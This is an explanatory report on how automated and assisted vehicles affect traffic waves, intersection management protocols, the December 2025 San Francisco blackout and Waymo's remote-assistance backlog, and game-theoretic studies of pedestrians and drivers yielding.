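The larger claims about fuel come from simulation. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained a controller by trial and error on recorded trips from Interstate 24, then simulated 200 vehicles in one lane behind a recorded car. With eight controlled cars (4%), fuel economy improved by more than 15% on trips with many waves. A 15% increase in miles per gallon corresponds to 13% less fuel for the same distance.

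The smoother traffic also carried fewer vehicles, because the controlled cars left larger gaps. When Lichtlé and colleagues allowed lane changes, other drivers filled some of those gaps. Throughput recovered, but traffic was less smooth. The researchers had also set the simulated human drivers to amplify waves at any speed below 18 metres per second (65 km/h). That is reasonable for studying how to remove waves, but the saving depends on real drivers behaving the same way.

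No comparable figure has emerged for the traffic as a whole during the road test. According to CPS-VO, a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems, the project team hoped for energy savings of at least 10%. Ameli and colleagues report that preliminary analyses "suggest a measurable impact" but don't say how large it was, and the summaries of the 2025 article and the final report give no measured saving either. The 52% reduction in variance behind one car shouldn't be taken as the effect of all 100 cars.

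### Factory cruise control makes waves worse

Field evidence suggests that ordinary ACC, which is already on more than half of new American cars, does not offer the same benefit. George Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two makes, fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour, and reported in 2021 that all seven lacked string stability. They also drove a line of identical cars with ACC switched on. A speed change of 6 miles per hour at the front grew to 25 at the back, where the last car's system switched itself off.

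*Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that human drivers keep traffic more stable than ACC cars do. In its main example, 25 people drove in single file along a straight road in Hefei, China, and no organised wave developed. Zhou and colleagues then simulated a line of ACC cars behind the same leader. All the followers used the same set of parameters, taken from Gunter's work, and small changes in the leader's speed grew into six stop-and-go waves.

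They compared the two groups in four of the Hefei runs, with these results:

| Run | Speed variation, humans | Speed variation, simulated ACC | Fuel, humans | Fuel, simulated ACC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | 5.9 km/h | 31.4 km/h | 6.1 L/100 km | 28.5 L/100 km |
| Mild disturbance | 11.6 km/h | 35.1 km/h | 6.3 L/100 km | 31.1 L/100 km |
| Strong disturbance | 26.8 km/h | 47.3 km/h | 7.4 L/100 km | 32.0 L/100 km |
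| Repeated stop-and-go | 7.2 km/h | 18.5 km/h | 8.2 L/100 km | 22.1 L/100 km |

Average speeds were nearly the same in each pair, but the ACC cars used 2.7 to 5 times as much fuel. Those multiples are too extreme to apply to real roads, because the simulated cars braked harder than real cars can. In the stable run, the ACC cars' root mean square acceleration (an average that gives extra weight to large values) was 6.2 metres per second squared, although the simulation limited speeding up to 3. To reach that average and still finish at about their starting speed, the cars must sometimes have braked at nearly 13 metres per second squared, and tyres on a dry road allow only about 8. A real system would have handed control back to its driver well before braking that hard, as the last car in Gunter's test did.

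A line of 24 identical ACC followers is also very unlikely on an ordinary road. If half of all drivers had ACC switched on and were scattered at random, the chance that a given 24 cars in a row all had it on would be about one in 17 million. Requiring the same make and gap setting would lower the chance further. Each human driver in the line would interrupt the pattern, which could make the result better or worse.

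A line of real drivers can stay smooth in conditions where a controller fitted to a real ACC system would be unstable, so engineers can't assume that replacing people with precise machines will calm traffic. But this doesn't show that people generally drive more smoothly than ACC. Zhou and colleagues describe their four runs as extending to "strongly amplified oscillation", and in the strong-disturbance run the human drivers were almost at a standstill 15% of the time. A fair test would put 25 real ACC cars behind the same leader, with the drivers free to take over.

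### Why people jammed on the ring but not in the platoon

In *Breaking Behavioral Uniformity in Traffic Flow*, Korbmacher and Tordeux (2026) conclude the opposite about human drivers, writing that controlled experiments have repeatedly shown human traffic to be string-unstable. The shape of the road could explain much of the disagreement.

If each driver enlarges a disturbance by 5%, it grows to about three times its original size after passing 24 followers in an open platoon, then leaves at the back. On a ring of 22 cars, it returns to the driver who started it and keeps growing, reaching 25 times its original size after three circuits. A tendency too weak to notice in the platoon can therefore produce a complete jam on the ring, so the two results are compatible.

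The ring also stops drivers from spreading out, whereas the line of cars in Hefei could lengthen. The cars in Arizona had an average of about 7 metres between them, and a driver who left more room left less for the others. The Arizona drivers were also told to close gaps, which gave them less freedom to leave extra room. In Hefei, the leader's speed limited how far the traffic could drift.

Speed alone is a poor explanation, because average speeds were similar, at 20 to 26 km/h on the Arizona ring (depending on the experiment and period) and 28 km/h in the stable Hefei run. Speed may still have contributed. Zhou and colleagues analysed 109 runs by 11 drivers and found that the 95th percentile of the time gaps people leave is smallest at about 24 km/h and grows at higher speeds. Drivers on the ring may therefore have been travelling near the speed at which they naturally leave the least slack.

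Zhou and colleagues think this changing gap protects human traffic. A driver with more room than necessary can give up some of it when the car ahead slows, so the next driver sees a smaller disturbance. By contrast, in data from 22 production ACC cars, the time gap was nearly constant at all speeds. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because the human and simulated lines differed in reaction delay, average gap and how much their behaviour varied, and the researchers did not change these one at a time.

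### Whether uniform behaviour is a risk

If all the cars in a line use the same controller, they also share its faults. Suppose each of them enlarges a slow wave by 5%. A single car that halves the wave would cancel the effect of 14 of the others, but no car will do this if they all have the same software and settings. However, a line of identical cars that each shrink the wave by 5% would be very stable, and a manufacturer that finds a fault can correct all of them with one update.

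Korbmacher and Tordeux worked out which differences help. In the simplest version of their model, cars on a ring respond only to their own gap and speed. Long waves die out if

(average time gap)² + (variance of the time gaps) ≥ 2/*k*

where *k* is again the acceleration for each metre of error, the same for every car. If all the gaps are equal, the variance is zero and each gap has to be at least √(2/*k*), the limit that also applied to ACC platoons. Unequal gaps add variance, so the average gap can be shorter and the traffic faster.

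They proved that the best arrangement in this model is the most unequal one, in which a single "buffer" car keeps a long gap and all the others keep the minimum. With 20 uniform cars and *k* at 0.5, each car needs a gap of 2 seconds, for a total of 40 seconds. If 19 of them keep 1 second, the buffer car needs √(80 − 19), or 7.8 seconds, and the total falls to 26.8 seconds. The same cars can then travel around the same ring almost 50% faster. The controlled car in Arizona acted as a similar buffer whenever it let the gap ahead of it grow.

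Variety can also make traffic less stable. In the same simple model, it does so when cars differ in how strongly they react but the average reaction stays the same. The 2025 paper *Noise-induced transition to stop-and-go waves in single-file traffic* is, as its title indicates, about random fluctuations that set off waves. Adding random behaviour to ACC to imitate people could therefore make traffic worse. There is a stronger case for deliberately giving a few cars longer gaps, or for correcting the shared controller.

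The formula for the buffer arrangement covers only the longest waves. Korbmacher and Tordeux note that shorter ones can still grow when cars differ, so they also tested the idea in simulations with more realistic driving models. A ring also has no lane changes, whereas on a motorway other drivers would move into the buffer car's 7.8-second gap, which is 78 metres long at 10 metres per second. Each one would shorten the gap that absorbs the waves, and the buffer car would have to drop back to restore it. Its owner gets a smoother ride, but other cars repeatedly cut in and most of the fuel savings go to the people behind.

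## Intersections shared by automated and human-driven cars

On a motorway, an automated car can smooth the traffic behind it just by driving steadily. But at a junction paths cross, so somebody has to go first. Traffic lights set the order for everyone who can see them, but they stop whole streams of cars while much of the junction stays empty. If computers drove every car, cars from different directions could cross that empty space a second or less apart.

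### Reserving space and time

Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas, designed a protocol for intersections shared by automated and human-driven cars, later known as Autonomous Intersection Management (AIM). *Sharing the Road* (Dresner and Stone, 2007) describes two kinds of program: a driver agent in each car and an intersection manager at each junction.

1. The approaching car sends a request that gives its size, arrival time, speed, and the lanes it will enter and leave by.
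2. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles. It simulates the car's path in small time steps and notes which tiles the car would occupy at each step.
3. If nobody else has reserved any of those tiles for the same moments, the manager reserves them and confirms. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the car can ask again.
4. The car crosses as the reservation specifies, within a small tolerance, and reports when it has left.

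Under SAE's J3216 taxonomy, the car is seeking agreement, but only with the manager. The cars do not need to communicate with each other, and each carmaker can write its own driver agent.

The protocol depends on three rules: a car may not enter without a reservation, it may hold only one at a time, and the manager guarantees a safe crossing to any car that keeps to its reservation. Under the first rule, a car stops before the junction if its request or the manager's reply is lost, because it has no confirmation. Any tiles the manager had already reserved stay empty for a moment. Au, Zhang and Stone conclude in *Autonomous Intersection Management for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* that a lost message can increase delays but does not compromise safety. They also cite separate work which found that the protocol prevents large pile-ups when a car breaks down halfway across.

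In simulations with only automated cars, the average delay reached about 0.35 seconds in heavier traffic, roughly a hundredth of the delay at traffic lights. All the delay figures for later schemes also come from simulations.

### Admitting human drivers through the traffic lights

A human driver can't receive the manager's confirmation or keep to a path timed in fractions of a second. At a junction that ran on reservations alone, every light would stay red, so human drivers could never cross. Dresner and Stone addressed this with FCFS-LIGHT, named after the "first come, first served" order in which the manager handles requests. It keeps traffic lights with their usual meanings. When a lane has a green light, anyone in it may go, and the manager closes every tile that a car from that lane could reach. An automated car facing a red light can still reserve a path through the remaining tiles.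 The yellow light lasts long enough for the last car to clear the closed tiles before the manager reopens them. Pedestrians and cyclists use push-button signals.

Suppose two roads cross, each with one lane in each direction, and people drive on the right. The junction has four tiles, each 3.5 metres wide. A human driver coming from the south has a green light and may go straight on or turn right, so the manager closes both eastern tiles. Car A, an automated car 4.5 metres long, is approaching from the north at 10 metres per second. Its light is red, but it sends the manager a request to enter the junction in 5 seconds and go straight on.

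| | West half | East half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North half | Car A, from 5.00 to 5.80 s | Closed for the green light |
| South half | Car A, from 5.35 to 6.15 s | Closed for the green light |

Both western tiles are free, so the manager confirms. Car B, also automated, approaches from the west to go straight on. It needs the south-west tile and then the south-east one, which is closed, so the manager refuses. The manager would refuse even if the human driver had already crossed and the road behind were empty, because its only information is that the light is green.

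If drivers from the south could turn left as well, the manager would also have to close the north-west tile and refuse car A. Most traffic lights resemble this second case. In Dresner and Stone's ALL-LANES pattern, every lane from one direction has a green light at once, and automated cars facing red can do little except turn right. Their SINGLE-LANE pattern gives a green light to one lane at a time, which leaves much more of the junction open to reservations. But their simulated junction had twelve incoming lanes, so a human driver had to wait for eleven other lanes. If each lane had 5 seconds of green, a driver who just missed it would wait 55 seconds.

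With half the cars automated and the ALL-LANES pattern, automated cars waited slightly less than human drivers, and the humans waited no longer than at ordinary lights. With 95% automated and the SINGLE-LANE pattern, average delay fell sharply, but the remaining human drivers waited much longer than the automated cars. They also waited longer than at ordinary lights when traffic was light, though less when it was heavy, because ordinary lights could not have coped with so many cars. Dresner and Stone argue that nobody would have a reason to oppose the system when it is introduced. That is fair when half the cars are automated, but the human drivers who remain at 95% would have a reason to oppose it.

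The manager can switch patterns without emptying the junction. It finds the latest time it has already reserved for a car under the old pattern and handles all later times under the new one. Because the two patterns never apply at the same time, a car admitted under one cannot collide with a car admitted under the other.

### Why most of the gain came after 90%

FCFS-LIGHT helped little until about 90% of cars were automated, partly because of the closed tiles and partly because automated cars often get stuck behind human drivers waiting at a red light.

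If a share *a* of the cars is automated and the cars queue in random order, an average of *a*/(1 − *a*) automated cars wait at the front of a lane, ahead of the first human driver. These cars can use reservations before a human driver blocks the lane. The average is one car when half the cars are automated, nine at 90%, and 99 at 99%. Most of the benefit therefore comes only when few human-driven cars remain.

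Sharon and Stone (2017), in *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections*, attribute the modest early gains to automated cars turning right on red. Human drivers are already allowed to do that in most of the United States, so the gains could vanish there.

### Reservations for partly automated cars

One remedy is to let more of the waiting cars make reservations. *Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (Au, Zhang and Stone, 2014) proposed SemiAIM, a version for cars that have a radio but still need a driver. Such a car describes what it can do, much as AI agents declare their skills under Agent2Agent. The manager then reserves every tile the car might touch, so the car doesn't have to specify one exact path.

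| Equipment | Request | Space reserved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radio only | To cross with the human driving | A whole row of tiles, for long enough to cover any likely speed |
| Radio and simple cruise control | To cross in a straight line at a constant speed | The tiles on that path at that speed |
| Radio and adaptive cruise control (ACC) | To follow the car ahead at a set distance | The tiles on the path behind that car |

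The manager has to reserve a row for longer when a car is controlled less precisely. On the small grid above, a car travelling at a steady 10 metres per second clears the junction in 1.15 seconds. If a human driver might arrive at any time within a one-second window and cross at anything from 5 to 10 metres per second, the manager has to keep the row free for 3.3 seconds, almost three times as long.

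The driver presses a button to request a reservation, waits for an "okay" light, and presses a button again to hand over control. If a car with ACC has no suitable car to follow, or the manager refuses, it requests to cross at constant speed. If that fails, it requests the whole row. If it still has no reservation when it reaches the junction, it stops, and the driver obeys the traffic light. A car with poor equipment, or one whose requests are refused, is therefore no worse off than a car with no equipment.

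Au and colleagues simulated traffic of 360 vehicles an hour in each lane. Average delay fell from 39.9 seconds with human-driven cars to 22.4 seconds with semi-automated ones, which is a 44% reduction, though they report 46%. Until about 40% of cars had the equipment, semi-automated cars did about as well as fully automated ones. Above that share, fully automated cars did better, and their delay approached zero when every car was fully automated.

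Cars with cruise control did only slightly better than cars with just a radio. This suggests that most of the gain came from being able to request a reservation rather than from driving precisely. Au and colleagues attribute the small difference to their simulated humans controlling their cars quite well. Real drivers who hesitate or look at their phones would need larger reservations, or would miss them. In further simulations, average delay depended on how many people insisted on driving themselves without any of the equipment.

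### Checking whether a human driver is there

The other remedy is for the manager to close the tiles on the path from a green lane only if a human driver is on that path or approaching it. Sharon and Stone's Hybrid AIM does this by adding a detector to each lane, such as a camera, a radar or a wire loop under the road. In the earlier example, car B would get its reservation as long as no human driver was coming from the south.

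The manager distinguishes human drivers from automated cars by counting. If the detector finds four vehicles in a lane and only three have requested reservations, at least one must have a human driver, so the path stays closed. If a request gets lost, the manager treats an automated car as human-driven, and somebody waits unnecessarily.

Sharon and Stone write that the count never misses a human driver. That is true only if the detectors find every car and each request comes from a different car. If one automated car posed as two, in a Sybil attack, its extra request would hide a human driver from the count. Human drivers must also not change lanes near the junction, since one who moved into an apparently empty lane could cross a path that the manager had just opened. Automated cars can reserve no more than 3.5 seconds ahead, which gives the detectors time to find every car.

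In simulation, automated cars waited less even when they made up only 1% of traffic. Queues and total throughput did not improve until their share exceeded 10%. A buyer could therefore benefit long before the city did. This avoids the problem with V2V radios and wave-smoothing cars, whose benefits go largely to people other than the buyer.

Turning rules affected the results as much as the protocol did. To encourage people to buy automated cars, Sharon and Stone recommend allowing human drivers only one movement from each lane while letting automated cars turn from any lane. This cut delays for automated cars in most conditions, but human drivers waited longer in medium and heavy traffic, so the incentive to switch would come partly from making human driving slower.

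More flexible lanes for everyone reduced congestion most. At a demand of 600 vehicles an hour per lane, they raised throughput from 4,989 to 6,242 vehicles an hour with no automated cars. Automating half the traffic while keeping the strict lanes raised it only to 5,367.

Better traffic lights also compete with automation. Parks-Young and Sharon (2022), in *Technical Report*, simulated Hybrid AIM at three real junctions in Utah, using traffic counts from a Friday in March 2019. These are the average delays at one of them, State Street at 800 North, with the existing turning rules:

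| Share of automated cars | Basic signal timing | Signals that adapt to traffic and detect waiting cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 42.6 s | 30.0 s |
| 10% | 41.0 s | 28.4 s |
| 50% | 34.2 s | 21.8 s |
| 90% | 15.3 s | 9.2 s |
| 100% | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |

With no automated cars, the better signals gave a shorter delay than the 31.6 seconds that basic signals gave with 60% of cars automated. Hybrid AIM provides some of the benefit before all cars are automated, but with basic signal timing, about a third of the total improvement still comes from replacing the last tenth of human drivers.

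At a second junction, with 60% of cars automated, average delay rose from 27.2 seconds when all cars followed the existing turning rules to at least 85.6 seconds when automated cars could turn from more lanes than human drivers could. Sharon and Stone describe a likely cause. An automated car turning right from the middle lane has to cross the path of human drivers in the right-hand lane. It can't get a reservation while they keep coming, so it waits at a green light and blocks the cars behind it.

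### A signal that tells people to follow

None of these schemes changes what the traffic lights mean. Liu, Hsieh and Kumar (2018), in *Safe Intersection Management for Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-Driven and Autonomous Vehicles*, treat this as a requirement, because human drivers can see the lights but can't send messages back to the intersection manager. When a light changes, a driver who saw green may be too close to stop, so the manager has to plan for cars that enter after the change. An automated car with a human driver behind it must also allow for that driver's slower reactions and weaker braking. Liu and colleagues formally prove that their design is safe if vehicles behave within the assumed limits.

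North Carolina State University's *Researchers Propose a Fourth Light on Traffic Signals* instead describes a proposed new signal, the "white phase", which starts when enough automated cars are approaching. These cars coordinate the order in which they cross, and each leads a group of human drivers. The white light means drivers should follow the car ahead, stopping if it stops and crossing if it crosses. When there are too few automated cars, the signal returns to red, yellow and green. The colour doesn't matter, and according to Fortune (2024) existing lights might even be enough.

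This avoids the blocking problem, since a human driver behind an automated car no longer has to wait for a green light. The researchers told Traffic Technology Today that they allow drivers 1.5 to 2.5 seconds to react and end the white phase if a driver falls too far behind. Drivers may not change lanes to pass the vehicle they are following. The instruction to follow is clearest where each lane allows only one movement. If the leading car turns left and the driver behind it wants to go straight, the leader has negotiated a path the driver won't use.

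The gains are again small when few cars are automated. NC State reports a 3% reduction in delay with 10% of cars automated and 10.7% with 30%. In the Traffic Technology Today interview, the researchers gave the same 3% figure, but a 10% reduction with half the cars automated. These figures are inconsistent unless the tests differed. The human-driven cars in the study also had radios, so the results don't cover cars without them. By 2024 the team had tried the idea with small model cars. A later study, reported in The Engineer's *Autonomous vehicles key to ‘white phase’ traffic flow efficiency*, added pedestrians and found that they would also wait less.

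The researchers expect teaching people the new signal to be the hardest part. Human drivers don't have to learn anything new for FCFS-LIGHT, but they must all understand the white phase, including visitors from places that don't have it.

### When the lights went out in San Francisco

A reservation manager needs electricity, and so do the traffic lights that cars fall back on when they can't get a reservation. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, where everybody stops and then goes in order of arrival. This fallback needs no equipment, although when people arrive at about the same time, they often use a glance or a wave to settle who goes first.

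Waymo's driverless taxis followed the same rule, but a car that was unsure could ask a remote worker to confirm that it should go, and it waited for an answer before moving. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and added to congestion. The company had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages.

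Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that some signals were out by noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. It said that requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm and that it suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

A queue like this can grow very quickly once requests arrive faster than they can be answered. If a team can answer 40 requests a minute and 35 arrive, hardly any cars wait long. If 50 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the newest request will take seven and a half minutes to reach the front. The queue grows even faster if each stopped car blocks others that then ask for help.

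Waymo had 829 cars in the area affected by the blackout at some point between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. This total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the number of cars stuck at dark signals. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops. People had to retrieve the cars in the remaining cases, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo at first treated the number of stops as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes a Waymo representative as saying that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

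*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists three such instances that affected the fire department, including an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency found 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks many more went unrecorded because staff were busy. Firefighters had to move a Waymo car out of their way at the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, well before requests surged, so the backlog doesn't explain every incident.

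Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The distinction is not entirely clear, because the cars' own software made them stop and wait. Requesting remote help is sensible when one car can't determine how to proceed, but a power cut puts hundreds in that position at once. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis were blocking others, and remote help may struggle to clear them if it treats each car as independent. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, so even if all of them were on duty, there would be only one for about every 43 cars.

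Waymo told the commission that it had since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Marking the region is a better remedy than hiring more operators, because one piece of information can replace many nearly identical requests, but the information has to reach the cars. San Francisco expects future disasters to include communications failures and earthquakes as well as power cuts, and it wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet.

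## How people respond to automated and assisted drivers

At a dark junction, one driver has to let another go first, and most would rather not wait. Game theorists study this conflict with the game of chicken, in which two people drive towards each other on a road wide enough for one car. Either can swerve onto the verge and lose time, but if neither does, they crash.

### Why a driver who always yields loses

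Suppose a clear run is worth 10 points, swerving costs 2 of them and a crash leaves nothing. These are your payoffs:

| | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You go straight | 0 | 10 |
| You swerve | 8 | 8 |

Your best choice is the opposite of the other driver's. If the other driver goes straight with probability *q*, going straight earns you an average of 10 × (1 − *q*) points and swerving earns 8, so going straight is better whenever *q* is below 20%. If the other driver always swerves, *q* is zero, so you can go straight every time and collect 10 points, while the other driver never gets more than 8.

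The other driver would have to go straight at least one time in five to deter you from doing the same. The worse the crash, the less often they would need to do it. If you lost 990 points in a crash instead of scoring zero, once in 500 encounters would be enough.

Drivers who meet repeatedly can average 9 points each by taking turns, compared with 8 if both always swerve.

### Pedestrians and cars that always stop

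*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies the game to people crossing the road. Pedestrians now usually give way to cars, even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose and can't rule out a drunk or distracted driver. They don't have that worry with an automated car that always stops.

Suppose crossing now saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and they would accept a million seconds of delay (about twelve days) to avoid being hit. Crossing is then worthwhile if the chance that the car won't stop is below 10 in a million, or one in 100,000. The pedestrian should therefore wait if one human driver in 10,000 would fail to stop, but should cross in front of an automated car that would fail only once in a million times.

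This works only if the car has room to brake and the pedestrian can tell that it is automated. Millard-Ball's argument depends on the second condition, according to The Drive. With the failure rates above, a pedestrian who couldn't tell the cars apart should keep waiting until about 91% of them were automated. Robotaxis lack the protection of blending in from the start, because pedestrians can recognize them by the sensors on their roofs.

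In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball imagines Manhattan in 2050, with pedestrians crossing wherever they like and automated cars stuck in gridlock. The cars could also exploit each other by cutting in, because the car behind is sure to brake. A city could respond with fences and jaywalking fines, or it could give the streets to pedestrians. Millard-Ball told HERE, a mapping company, that the model is "certainly not a prediction".

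### A vehicle that doesn't always give way

Roboticists use the term "freezing robot" for a machine that yields so often that it gets nowhere. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a possible solution on a small self-driving vehicle. When the vehicle's path was about to conflict with a pedestrian's, its software chose randomly between full and half speed every half second. The chance of choosing half speed rose as the two got closer but never reached 100%.

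Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times. For safety it moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the pedestrians had to take small steps from tile to tile, which slowed them by a similar factor. The pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested situations. That figure is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost, which pushed the results towards an even split.

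The pedestrians' behaviour fitted the model best if they treated a collision as no worse than a 3-second delay. Soni and Fox would expect a figure in the millions for real traffic. They suggest that people were avoiding an intrusion on their personal space as well as a collision, but the vehicle was also too slow to pose much danger. The trial didn't compare this vehicle with one that always yields, so it doesn't show that occasionally refusing to yield reduces exploitation.

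The study produced one clear example of exploitation. A passenger on board could stop the vehicle at any moment and had to do so three times. All three pedestrians said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive if no one on board could have stopped the vehicle.

Machines may be able to get fair treatment by acting fairly, not only by posing a threat. In economic games played for money, people cooperate less with machines than with other people, a gap researchers call the machine penalty. According to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, agents built on large language models could close this gap by acting fairly, but not by acting selfishly or altruistically.

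### Giving way with automatic help

In those cases one side is a machine, but having some automatic help may also change how a driver treats another human driver. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) tested this in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* by having people play chicken against each other using small robot cars.

The 300 participants drove the cars from home through a web browser, watching through an onboard camera. They were split into 150 pairs, and each pair met head-on ten times on a single-lane road. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%. Drivers could earn up to $1.50 in each round, but they earned less the later they arrived and nothing after 30 seconds. Both cars in a pair had the same equipment, and both drivers knew what it was.

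Braking assistance stopped a car once when it got close to an obstacle, and the driver then had to decide what to do. Steering assistance swerved the car off the road at the last moment. Some pairs had both systems and some had neither. Half the pairs in the main experiment could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", which the other driver could see only while facing the sender's car.

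| Automatic help | One driver gave way, no messages | Pair took turns, no messages | Pair took turns, with messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.6% of rounds | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | Similar to braking alone | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Braking assistance made drivers more likely to give way, probably because the slower cars gave each driver time to see what the other was doing. It didn't clearly reduce crashes, and the small rise in turn-taking without messages could be due to chance.

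Steering help reduced crashes, but it also removed the reason to give way. Say two drivers who both go straight get 8.5 points instead of zero, because their cars swerve quickly and late. Going straight then earns 8.5 or 10 and swerving early always earns 8, so going straight is better whatever the other driver does. In the experiment, drivers with steering help approached faster, and without messaging they left the swerve to the machine 88.3% of the time.

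Messaging didn't fix this, partly because drivers often didn't use it. They sent at least one message in 42.3% of cases without any help and in 15.3% with steering help. The cars had often passed each other before a message could arrive, so with steering help a message got through only 5.3% of the time.

It is less clear whether the drivers lost anything by giving up the courtesy of taking turns. When messaging was available, drivers with steering help earned an average of $0.654 a round, compared with $0.558 for those without any help, and they earned more than even the pairs who successfully took turns. However, participants were more satisfied with a partner who gave way to them, regardless of how much they earned.

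The pairs with both systems provide the stronger evidence of harm. Their cars stopped, then crept forward and swerved slowly, so taking turns would have been their best strategy. Yet when they could send messages, they took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, about a fifth as often as pairs without any help.

A further 30 pairs, all with messaging, had steering help for only half of the game. When it came on after the fifth round, drivers quickly stopped giving way. When it was turned off after the fifth round, they didn't give way significantly more often than if it had stayed on. This suggests that a habit can outlast the technology that caused it, but the evidence is limited to 15 pairs and five rounds of at most 30 seconds each. Those pairs also had no earlier custom of taking turns that they could return to.

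### Real cars and virtual ones

People might simply care less about others when they drive a toy through a browser. Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, compared the robot cars with virtual ones in a study of 240 people in 120 pairs. The controls, payments and view were nearly the same, and everyone knew whether the cars were real. These are the results without steering help:

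| | Crashes, virtual cars | Crashes, robot cars | Turn-taking, virtual cars | Turn-taking, robot cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without messages | 18.7% | 11.3% | 15.3% | 4.7% |
| With messages | 22.7% | 10.7% | 17.3% | 24.7% |

The results for robot cars are almost identical to the 2023 figures, so the new evidence is mainly about virtual cars. Drivers crashed less when they knew the cars were real. They also took turns more often, but only if they could send messages. Without messages, people driving real cars waited longer before swerving, which left the other driver less time to notice that they had given way.

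No participant with steering help took turns in any version of the game. One of them "wasn't really concerned about the other driver". A participant without steering help explained taking turns by saying, "I am courteous in real life."

Shirado and colleagues also report that steering help raised the share of purely self-interested driving from 19.4% to 66.6%. This overstates the change in people's motives. Swerves made by the machine don't count in the driver's favor, so drivers who rely on steering help tend to be classified as selfish, whatever their reason. The disappearance of turn-taking is more convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on that scoring.

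### Programming a car in advance

In 2019 Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch reported what looks like the opposite result in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*. In their study, people programmed their cars to be more cooperative than they were when driving themselves.

Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, with 96 Americans in groups of four. Whenever a participant's simulated car stopped, the air conditioner could either run for their own comfort or stay off to save energy. Half of the participants decided at each stop, and the others programmed the car beforehand. Those who programmed it were more likely to leave the air conditioner off. In later experiments, the effect persisted when people could change their minds, and it didn't depend on whether the others in the group cooperated.

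People make less selfish decisions when they program a machine ahead of time, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). The whole project had 1,225 participants. Gratch had expected people to become more selfish when a machine acted for them. The researchers' explanation is that an immediate reward, such as cool air, is less tempting when people decide in advance. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found a similar benefit in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss, though the benefit was smaller when people and artificial agents played in the same group.

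Both findings can be true because the machines did different jobs. In de Melo's experiment, the car carried out its owner's choice, and leaving the air conditioner off was equally uncomfortable whether the owner decided in advance or on the spot. Shirado's drivers always decided on the spot, but steering help protected them from the consequences of refusing to yield. A person could therefore program a car generously and still drive it selfishly when relying on emergency steering.

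None of these experiments tested that combination, and they differed in other ways too. The air-conditioning game had no crash to avoid and no oncoming driver who could return a favour. A better test would have people program their cars in advance for a game of chicken, with steering help for half of them.

### Robotaxis in the street

The operator of a robotaxi fleet, rather than the passenger, programs how readily the cars yield. By late 2024, at least, Waymo's cars did not quite behave like those in Millard-Ball's model. Ionescu (2024) recounts in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* that the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen of them failing to stop at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. Waymo replied that its cars look for "signals of pedestrian intent", such as forward motion, and might not stop if cars alongside don't, according to Slashdot's *Should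 Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* Fowler had taken one step off the kerb and then stood still to see what the cars would do, but he argued that California law still required them to stop.

Waymo then made its cars more assertive. SFist (2025) reported that by June 2025 they were starting to roll at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) reports that Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product manager, said "confidently assertive" driving was necessary to expand in San Francisco and that overly passive cars become disruptive. Waymos used to wait at four-way stops for anyone who arrived at the same time, but Bindley describes one that set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Police in San Bruno stopped another for an illegal U-turn.

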